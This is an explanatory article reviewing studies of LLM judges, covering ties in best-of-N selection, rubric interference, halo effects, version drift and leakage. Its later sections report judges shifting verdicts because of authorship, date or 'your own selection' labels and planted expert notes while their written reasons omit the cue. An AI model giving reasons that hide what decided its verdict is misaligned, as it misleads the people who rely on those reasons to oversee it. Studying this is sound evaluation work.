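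*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, shows how ties can affect a selection. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate responses for each prompt. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data.

Across all answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. Within a single prompt, it was only 0.27. The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and both sets of scores reflect this. About three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts. Agreement about which prompts get better answers doesn't help anyone choose among four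 answers to the same prompt.

The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of candidates for the same prompt. In the appendix's sample of 500, at least two candidates tied for first place on 99% of prompts. Selection recovered 21.0% of the possible gain, on a scale from a random pick (0%) to always finding the best candidate (100%). The system picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

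So on nearly every prompt in that sample, several candidates tied for the top score and the system picked one of them at random. Saying that the chosen answer scored highest would be true but quite misleading, because it leaves out the tie and the random draw.

Other set-ups give less extreme results. The 99% is more than twice what Gondara and colleagues found for the same scale, perhaps because Landesberg's four candidates came from closely related models and were harder to tell apart. Recovery also varied by judge, from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set in the main experiment, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. A high validation figure may therefore depend on which candidates were compared.

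A small margin means the choice could easily have gone the other way, but it's only a weak sign that the choice was wrong. In Landesberg's data, sending the prompts with the smallest margins to a better judge worked no better than sending random ones, partly because nearly all the margins were zero, and partly because a judge can be confidently wrong about a set of mediocre answers, and those errors tend to be serious. Asking the judge for five scores and averaging them reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%. The spread of the five scores also predicted where a second opinion would help better than the margin did, with a correlation of 0.26 compared with close to zero for the margin.

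### Comparing candidates in pairs

A judge produces far fewer ties when it compares two candidates directly than when it scores each one separately. Landesberg tried both methods on 7,000 pairs with the same judge. Separate scoring left 59.8% of the pairs tied, and direct comparison left 3.9%. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though both figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately bad answer. The judge could evidently tell the answers apart in most of the pairs it had tied, but its separate scores didn't reflect the difference.

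Pairwise comparison loses the score table. For the refund replies, a pairwise log might read "B over A, B over C, A over C", which would not show that B beat A on tone alone, or how close the result was. A judge could compare the replies on each criterion separately, which would restore part of the table, but not the number of points by which B led.

Comparisons may not produce a ranking, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such inconsistencies among the answers of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Newer judges may be more consistent, but candidates from a single generator are usually close in quality, and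 GPT-4-Turbo did worst on close candidates. When the preferences form a cycle, every candidate has lost to another, so the winner depends on the rule the builder added to break the cycle.

Presentation order can also decide the result. Gondara and colleagues compared each pair once and always showed the earlier-listed answer first. On prompts with four candidates, one judge selected the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time and another selected the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would be about 25%. A user who saw only the final ranking would not know that list order had affected it.

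Pairwise comparison does not always improve accuracy. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four candidates, they did worse than when they scored each candidate separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% in the main experiment that neither number should be taken as typical. Still, builders should check that pairwise comparison improves accuracy before they give up readable scores.

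### How much a choice among n candidates can explain

Even a perfect record of the selection would account for only a small part of the information in the output. A choice among n candidates carries at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question, so a choice among 16 carries at most four bits. Ties reduce the information that the judge's scores provide. If all 16 candidates get the same score, the tie-break alone determines the choice.

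Specifying the text of a reply takes far more information than choosing it from a few drafts. Suppose the generator writes 100 words and has two equally likely options for each. Specifying that reply takes 100 bits, and choosing it from 16 drafts supplies at most 4 of them. The other bits, at least 96, come from the generator before selection begins.

Another way to measure the effect of selection is to ask how much it changes the odds of each possible reply. Under best-of-16, no reply can become more than 16 times as likely as it was before, because it can win only if it turns up in one of the 16 draws. That limit is the same 4 bits. The average effect is smaller. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the change in likelihood for each reply and averages it over the replies that the system sends. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in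 *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (2.65 bits). The replies the system sends are therefore, on a geometric average, at most about six times as likely with selection as they would be from the generator alone.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit, and sometimes a loose one. If the generator can produce just two replies, each half the time, and the judge scores one higher, the formula's value keeps growing with the number of drafts, but the divergence never exceeds one bit. Their proof assumes that no two outputs have the same score, which is untrue of many judges. The limit still holds if the system breaks ties at random, because that amounts to adding a tiny random number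 to every score.

A few bits can still matter a great deal. Beirami and colleagues also show that, by the judge's own scores, the selected output beats a single draw from the generator at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 94% for 16 candidates. Those few bits may also cover what a customer cares about. Suppose the shop's generator refuses a certain kind of refund in 90% of its drafts, and the judge prefers drafts that grant it. With 16 drafts, there is an 81% chance that at least one grants the refund, in which case the customer gets it. The criteria would then explain most of why this customer got the money.

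Now suppose only one draft in a thousand grants the refund. The chance that any of the 16 does so is 1.6%, and nearly every customer gets a refusal, whatever the rubric rewards. The shop can't tell from the score tables which situation it is in. It would have to generate many more drafts for the same request and count the refusals.

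## Second test: does each score measure the criterion it is named after?

Recomputing the winner can show that the scores led to the choice, but not that the tone score measures tone. Reply B beat A only because its tone score was higher. If B's 5 came from something other than tone, such as where the word "tone" appeared in the prompt, the explanation in the score table is wrong.

A score that measures its criterion should change when a reply gets better or worse on that criterion, and stay the same when anything else about the reply changes. The shop can test both by editing a reply. Suppose reply B correctly gives the customer 30 days to return the item, and somebody changes that to 60. The reply is now wrong but just as polite, so its accuracy score should fall and its tone score should stay at 5. Taking out the apology should lower the tone score but not the accuracy score.

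### Changing one thing at a time

A judge that gives every reply a 5 would pass half of this test, because irrelevant changes never affect its score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested both whether scores change when the criterion is affected and whether they stay the same when it isn't. The criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader ("this basin" became "all basins") or more confident (by removing "may"). Others changed only the formatting, register or clause order. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited judged whether the second sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence allowed, and the researchers kept only the edits that had worked as intended.

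Seven judges, mostly small and cheap models, then graded the sentences. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most edits that mattered, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout the fewest, at 9.3%. When an edit only removed a hedge, the judges missed it about four times in five.

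The shop shouldn't expect its own judge to miss two thirds of all differences, because the researchers made these edits as small as they could, and a judge may detect a small change without moving its grade past the cut-off. But candidates from one generator often differ in details this small, and some of them matter to the customer, such as whether a sentence about a refund includes the word "may".

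It is also hard to be sure that an edit is harmless. Some of the padding that Chen and colleagues first used, such as "as is well known", added a claim. The researchers dropped all the edits that lengthened a sentence because annotators disagreed about them so often. The study therefore did not directly test the effect of length, one of the most likely things to distort a score, although the grades were only weakly correlated with sentence length (0.03 to 0.11).

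### The other criteria

Many judges read the whole rubric in one call, so the other criteria can influence a score. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and tests for it with four operations:

- adding criteria, by judging a criterion alone and then together with the rest of the rubric;
- removing criteria, by comparing a large set with a smaller one drawn from it;
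- reordering the criteria;
- inserting unrelated criteria taken from other conversations.

The answer and the criterion of interest stay the same each time, so the verdict should too. The table shows the results when Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, judged criteria together instead of one at a time.

| Dataset | Criteria per answer | Verdicts that stayed the same | Answers on which every verdict stayed the same |
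|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (met or unmet) | up to 10 | 88.7% | 36% |
| ResearchQA (0 to 4) | up to 8 | 72.0% | 25% |
| FLASK (1 to 5) | 3 | 70.1% | 41% |

The 36% for HealthBench means that only about one verdict in nine changed, and most answers had enough criteria for at least one change. Chance explains little of this, because repeated runs with the same prompt agreed at 0.98 or more. Reporting that 0.98 as the judge's reliability would miss the problem because, as Zhu points out, agreement between repeated runs of one prompt measures only the randomness in how the model generates text.

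FLASK, with three criteria on a five-point scale, is the closest to the shop's rubric. The sum of its three scores changed by 1.26 points on average, or 0.42 points per criterion. That is about four times the margin by which B won. The winner would stay the same if every candidate's score changed by the same amount, but the study looked at one answer at a time, so it doesn't show how often the winner would change.

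In one FLASK example, a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, judged an answer that named a business term without citing a source. When it scored factuality alone, it gave 3 out of 5 and commented that the concept was accurate but had no citation. When it scored all three criteria together, it gave factuality 2 and commented that the answer gave no factual evidence, while comprehension rose from 3 to 4. The total stayed at 10, so with equal weights the answer's chance of being chosen over other answers wouldn't have changed, but a user reading the scores would have got a different account of its strengths.

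The other operations had similar effects. On ResearchQA, reordering the criteria left all of Qwen3-32B's scores unchanged for only 22% of answers, and inserting unrelated criteria did so for only 20%. The average change in a score also grew with the number of criteria, from 0.20 points with two to 0.36 with eight.

The researchers' remedy, SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment), trains a judge to write about each criterion as if it had been given no other. The judge first writes its assessment for all the criteria together. A slowly updated copy of the same model then processes what the judge wrote about each criterion, given only that criterion, and training pulls the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's. This training requires no human labels.

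SARA often helped a great deal. On ResearchQA, it raised the share of answers with no changed score from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%. SARA helped much less when a model reasoned at length before answering. Qwen3-14B rose from 22% to 29% with this reasoning and from 23% to 52% without it. The gain was probably smaller because the reasoning mixes the criteria and the training procedure can't easily separate them.

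A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. After SARA, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the stronger model GPT-4.1 on HealthBench fell from 77.3% to 73.1% when it judged criteria together. Judging criteria separately doesn't always improve accuracy either. Before any training, the two smallest models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw the whole rubric, while the two larger ones agreed slightly less often. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that asking about all the criteria at once usually lowered accuracy. Even when separate calls are no more accurate, they make a score easier to explain, because the judge never saw the other criteria and their wording can't have affected the score.

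### Overall impression

A judge that sees only the tone criterion still reads the whole reply, so it may rate the tone higher when the reply is accurate and complete. To measure this halo effect, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, treated 12 language models like human examiners. The models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1,000 points, and up to 1,400 English essays that two trained people had also scored. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and most of the analyses before collecting the data.

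Correlated scores alone don't prove a halo effect, since good writers tend to be good at several things. This caution applies to the very high correlations between criteria that Feuer and colleagues found. It also applies to the Brazilian essays, where the correlation between competencies was 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and 0.64 for the human scores. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the harshness of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then correlated the parts of the scores it didn't predict. These correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

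When six cheap judges scored 125 essays again with a separate call for each competency, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The size of the effect is uncertain because one of the six did not improve and Sunkavalli added this experiment after the registered ones.

The registered comparison between the judges and people used the judges' scores on the Portuguese essays and people's scores on English ones, and the judges did slightly worse. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the trained raters, and the judges did better.

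| English essays | Halo among judges | Halo of the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater, and the median judge showed less than either rater. This is substantial evidence against the claim that language models are unusually prone to blurring criteria together. A school that accepts a trained rater's separate marks for ideas and organisation has no reason, based on these results, to reject a model's. Other human ratings also seem to blur criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report a correlation of 0.94 between human scores for "correctness" and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a widely used set of rated chatbot answers.

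Sunkavalli nevertheless calls the question unresolved. The second comparison came after the first result was known, and the estimates depend heavily on the method. The same human raters scored 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges.

### Severity and the model version

Raters also differ in severity, meaning how harshly they mark. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored an average of 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below, a spread of 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. On the English essays, the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. A range over 11 judges will usually be wider than a gap between two people, but Sunkavalli's like-for-like comparison still found the judges 8 to 15 times more spread out. The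 usual measure of quality, correlation with human scores, does not show these differences in severity, and it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge.

A judge's severity matters less for choosing among candidates than for most other uses, because the same reply wins if the judge takes half a point off every reply's tone score. Severity does matter if the shop sends only replies that score at least 4, or tells someone that a reply "scored 3 out of 5 for accuracy", because a more lenient judge might have given the same reply a 4.

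A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the work, and then it doesn't cancel out. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which narrowed the range of scores. On the third set they showed no such difference, and on the fourth they were harsher on weak essays. If a judge narrowed the range of the shop's tone scores in this way but not its accuracy scores, tone would have less influence on the choice than its published weight suggests.

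Severity also changed with the model version, in both directions.

| Change of version | Average change in score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Scaled to a range of 1 to 5, the largest of these shifts would be about half a point. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change. So a new version can change both how high the scores are and which essays score well. All the judges ran on one company's servers, and the study can't separate changes in a model from changes in how the company ran it.

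Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have been enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest would have required about 100. But this check requires access to both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study. An auditor who wants to rerun the judge behind a disputed choice could also find that the model is no longer available.

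### The wording of the rubric

If two versions of a rubric mean the same thing, they should produce the same scores. Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics and ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient under each wording. In Portuguese the two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.89), but in English they agreed much less (0.56). *PReMISE* (2026) includes this check in a rubric audit by measuring how well a judge's scores under the original rubric match its scores under paraphrases.

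A judge's reliability can differ from one criterion to the next. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), every model tested was unreliable when it rated the "understandability" of chatbot conversations, with coefficients of 0.34 to 0.53, but the coefficients for naturalness, coherence and engagingness reached 0.70 to 0.87. More detailed prompts made the scores more consistent. A single reliability figure for a whole rubric would hide the differences between criteria. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an answer on each line of a checklist. These rates also show the developer which lines to rewrite.

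Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdicts could be predicted from the rubric's wording alone. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether answers from four models met the criteria in HealthBench. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict those verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on "met" and "unmet" verdicts, was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common verdict. For two of the four models, however, its ordinary accuracy was 83% and 84%, below the 89% and 88% from that same strategy of always guessing the more common verdict.

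The result is real, but it doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Someone who has seen only the questions in an exam can often guess which ones most students will fail, and those guesses will match a fair examiner's marks. Criteria that demand a specific drug dose may be hard to meet in the same way. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association and that they haven't established a cause. One way to test this explanation would be to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts. If it predicted those equally well, the judge would probably not be at fault.

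A general effect of wording also can't explain why one candidate beat another, because the judge applies the same criterion to all of them. If the wording alone decided the verdict, every candidate would get the same mark. The criterion would then have no influence on the choice, and listing it in the rubric would be misleading.

Bagaria and colleagues then ran two experiments to look for the cause. In the first, another, smaller model wrote one answer to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The judge assessed both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. It marked the criterion as met for 59% of the answers written to meet it and 40% of those written to violate it. This is poor performance, even allowing for mistakes by the model that wrote the answers.

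The second experiment is weaker evidence. The researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion, kept the answer the same, and expected the verdict to flip. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. But in nearly all the other cases, the judge said that the answer met neither version, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics". Both experiments used a single small judge that is now old, so they are a good reason to test a current judge but weak evidence of how it would do.

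### Agreement with people and with other judges

Developers usually check a judge's scores against human ratings, or against another judge's scores when human ratings are too expensive. Rao and Callison-Burch give a reason to distrust checking one judge against another. They compared language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. All the judges received the same criteria for the same 5,003 items, which came from seven public datasets with human ratings.

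The decision models were seldom significantly less accurate than the language models, which cost at least 16 times as much to run. On all seven groups of items with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. The language models also repeated 96% of the wrong answers that one decision model, Jev, had been most confident about, when about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The pattern held whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Two judges that agree on an accuracy score may therefore both be measuring something other than accuracy.

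One possible reason is that human raters follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. On a set of essays by learners of English, the raters put 36% of their scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put no more than about 4% there. These judges may have applied the criterion's wording more strictly than the raters, who had their own instructions. But Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and it doesn't fit the Decider, whose scores on those essays were about as close to the raters' scores as the raters' scores were to one another.

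Human ratings can mislead as well. In a set of long answers to questions from the public, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68% of the human ratings, about as many as the judges did. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs from four well-known test sets, where chance is 50%. Before a developer cites agreement with human ratings as evidence that a score measures accuracy, it is worth checking how often a rule that ignores accuracy matches the same ratings.

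### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Researchers met the same problem earlier in concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These neural networks predict in two steps. In a bird classifier, the first part scores named concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized", and the second part predicts the species from those scores. A rubric-based selector has the same structure, with the judge as the first part and the weighted sum as the second.

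The named scores turned out to carry more than their names suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reviews the evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can score a concept accurately while relying on parts of the image that have nothing to do with it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in the same year that scores on a continuous scale can pass on information about other concepts or about the final answer. This is called leakage, and it takes two forms:

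$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A tells you about B. C_i is the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i is the network's representation of it, C_j is another concept and Y is the final label. In the first form, the shop's tone scores would give more information about a reply's accuracy than the reply's real tone does. In the second, they would give more information about which reply is best than the replies' real tone does.

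The shop could test for the first form by having people rate tone and accuracy for a few hundred replies. It would then check whether the judge's tone scores predict the human accuracy ratings better than the human tone ratings do. If so, the judge's tone scores are partly measuring accuracy. Human ratings also have a halo effect, so this test will tend to understate the problem.

A low leakage figure is reassuring only if the system uses its concept scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, and the one with almost none predicted the label directly from the image, so its concept scores did not affect the decision. A judge that gives an overall verdict separately from its criterion scores could show little leakage for the same reason.

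*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) studies a version closer to current judges, in which a model trained on images and text labels the concepts instead of human experts. The model's labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', and the networks trained on them could still predict the right final label from poor concepts. Good choices are therefore weak evidence that the scores behind them measure the criteria they are named after.

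Judges are only partly comparable to concept bottlenecks. Concept bottlenecks often leak because training rewards the whole network for correct final answers, even when a concept score helps by carrying information about something other than its concept. The shop's system does not reward a prompted judge with fixed weights for this kind of leakage. Training a scoring model on which answers people preferred can reward it again.

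Language models can also pass information between criteria without such training. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. When Qwen3-14B judged several criteria in one call, 17% of its attention while writing about the second criterion went to what it had written about the first. SARA cut this to 5%. The interference study measured attention on only ten answers, and attention is an uncertain guide to what caused an output, but these results are consistent with the changed verdicts.

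One remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, which leaves less room for extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this approach ad hoc. In a selection system, it would also produce more ties.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless, and even necessary, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A network that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets that information another way. On this view, it matters more whether the network responds properly when a person corrects a concept score. The shop can apply the same test by replacing the judge's scores with a person's and checking whether the best reply is chosen.

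The defence supports the quality of a choice better than it supports the explanation. Suppose the shop's rubric has no criterion for promises the shop can't keep, and the judge lowers the tone score of any reply that contains one. The shop will probably send better replies. But an employee who reads in the log that a reply lost on tone will try to make it friendlier, and the next draft will contain the same promise.

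## Third test: do the written reasons name what moved the verdict?

If the judge had given a reason that mentioned the promise, the employee in the last example would have known what to fix. But a plausible reason can leave out whatever decided the verdict. A tester can check for this by changing something that might influence the judge, then seeing whether the verdict changes and whether the reason mentions what the tester changed.

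### The cue-swap test

A label is the easiest thing to change, because the replies can stay the same. The tester shows the judge two replies, each with a label that should not matter, such as a note on who wrote it, and asks for a verdict and a reason. Then the tester swaps the labels, keeps the replies in the same order, and asks again. If the verdicts change consistently, the labels must be responsible, because any preference for the reply shown first affects both runs equally.

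In an invented example, the shop takes 100 pairs of refund replies, labels one reply in each pair "senior agent" and the other "trainee", and runs the judge twice, swapping the labels between runs.

| The judge's two verdicts (invented figures) | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Reply 1 both times | 40 |
| Reply 2 both times | 34 |
| Whichever reply had the "senior agent" label | 22 |
| Whichever reply had the "trainee" label | 4 |

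Swapping the labels changed 26 verdicts, 22 toward the reply with the senior label and 4 toward the reply with the trainee label. The judge chose reply 1 in 62 pairs when that reply had the senior label and in 44 when it had the trainee label, a net shift of 18 points. The 4 may be noise, since a judge can give different verdicts in identical runs. Noise should be about as common in each direction, so if those 4 are noise, about 4 of the 22 probably are too, and the label probably decided about 18 verdicts. The shop could check by running the judge twice with the same labels.

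The shop then reads all 200 reasons and finds that 3 mention who wrote the reply. Someone who read only the reasons would conclude that authorship hardly mattered.

The written reasons are misleading when the label changes the verdicts but goes unmentioned. If the verdicts had stayed the same, omitting the labels would have been correct, so a low count of mentions is not a fault in itself.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

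Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge* (2025). They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for creative writing. Some labels dated the text to 1950 or 2025, and others attributed it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950. None of the reasons either judge gave mentioned a label.

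*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: source, date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It again used 100 pairs from each dataset. The table shows how the date labels affected verdicts on the stories.

| Judge (LitBench) | Net shift towards "2025", in points | Reasons that mention the date |
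|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

A net shift of 71 points means Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs. For each of those pairs, it wrote a reason for preferring one story and then a reason for preferring the other, and it never mentioned the date.

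On the factual questions, the date appeared more often in two judges' reasons, 57% of Qwen3-235B's and 46% of Gemma 3 27B's, but their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. The other four judges' reasons never mentioned it, though GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points and Llama 3 70B's by 37.

A date is arguably relevant to a factual answer, because an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, and a judge that can't check every claim might reasonably favor a newer one. That would justify the shift in verdicts, but it wouldn't explain why the judge failed to mention the date, since it could have given this reason. The justification is also weaker for short stories, where the largest shift occurred.

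Labels that had almost no effect also appeared in the judges' reasons. On ELI5, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Whether a reason mentions a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label affected the verdict.

Marioriyad and colleagues define their shift as the share of verdicts that change, but they report the net shift, which leaves out changes that cancel. Small net shifts, such as the −6 to +4 points for gender, could easily be noise with only 100 pairs. The mention rate covers all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the labels didn't change, so we can't tell from Qwen3-235B's 57% how often its reasons mentioned the date when the date decided the verdict.

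The prompt also made the judge more likely to leave factors out of its explanation. It called for "a brief explanation" and put the chosen response before the reason, so the judge had already chosen when it began to explain. A judge required to list everything it considered might have mentioned more.

### Newer judges

These judges are old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun that counts how often the newest ones mention labels. Recent studies show that labels still shift scores and verdicts, though often by less.

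Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen". Average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they hid effects on single documents that were sometimes much larger and went in different directions. Sonnet scored an article on chess 0.77 points higher when the filename credited a rival company's model than when it named nobody, but the same change slightly lowered its score for another document. Popov asked only for a number, so there are no written reasons to check.

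*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The judges rated sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. Each set was labeled either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own selection" label, by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection. In a second experiment, on research proposals, the same label raised novelty scores and lowered feasibility scores. A label can therefore change which criterion appears to explain a choice. The paper analyzes the scores, but not how often the judges' justifications mention the label.

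Some labels get into a judge's prompt by accident. If a system revises its drafts and scores them again, the prompt may still contain the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, with or without a note that gave a revision number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4 on a 0-to-5 scale. The note lowered the average scores of seven judges, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect, though both were tested on only one combination of model and task.

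A note from an authority can have the same effect. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) attributed a dissenting opinion to either an "expert" or an assistant in another session, without changing its argument. GPT-5.6-terra reversed its decision 3.6 points more often when the dissent came from the "expert", though this result barely reached statistical significance. Access to evidence may not solve the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database for itself confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still marked the work as failed after a false note from a supposed expert.

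Newer judges do sometimes name a cue. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that preferred an answer with citations usually described it as better supported or easier to verify. But GPT-5.5 could also mention the citations when it declared a tie, so here too a mention didn't show that the cue had counted. Citations are also easier to admit to than a filename, because a reader may think they deserve credit. (Experiments that plant hints in questions put to reasoning models have found similar omissions.)

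For the shop, the easiest precaution is to remove filenames, model names, draft numbers and old scores from the judge's prompt. That won't help with cues inside the replies, such as length or tone.

### Fixing the evidence before the scores

Another approach is to make the judge collect evidence before scoring. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared three protocols, using five open-weight judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 pairs of summaries.

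- The direct-verdict judge picks the better summary, or declares a tie, and explains briefly.
- The criteria-guided judge does the same after instructions to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- The evidence-first judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and adds up the scores.

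In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been much better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92.

The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone without changing its facts. The criteria-guided judge was swayed the most. Padding moved 9 to 14% of its verdicts towards the padded summary, compared with 4 to 11% for the direct-verdict judge and 0 to 2% for the evidence-first judge. The results for confident tone were almost the same.

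So written criteria made these judges easier to sway, even though one of the criteria was conciseness, which should have counted against padding. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency reward an assertive tone. Criteria may also let a judge justify its preferences in respectable terms, for example by calling padding "completeness". The explanations show a similar pattern, with 48 to 70% of the criteria-guided ones echoing the cue under padding, compared with 30 to 55% of the direct ones. But the ranges overlap and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between these two protocols is less certain than the advantage of the evidence-first protocol.

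The label experiments had five conditions: no labels, "true" labels, flipped labels, an uninformative badge, and flipped labels followed by the "true" ones. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older summarising software, though in most experiments a language model had written both. In the last condition, the judge could revise its verdict after seeing the "true" labels. The direct-verdict and criteria-guided judges changed 75 to 85% of their verdicts, and the evidence-first judges changed 5 to 22%.

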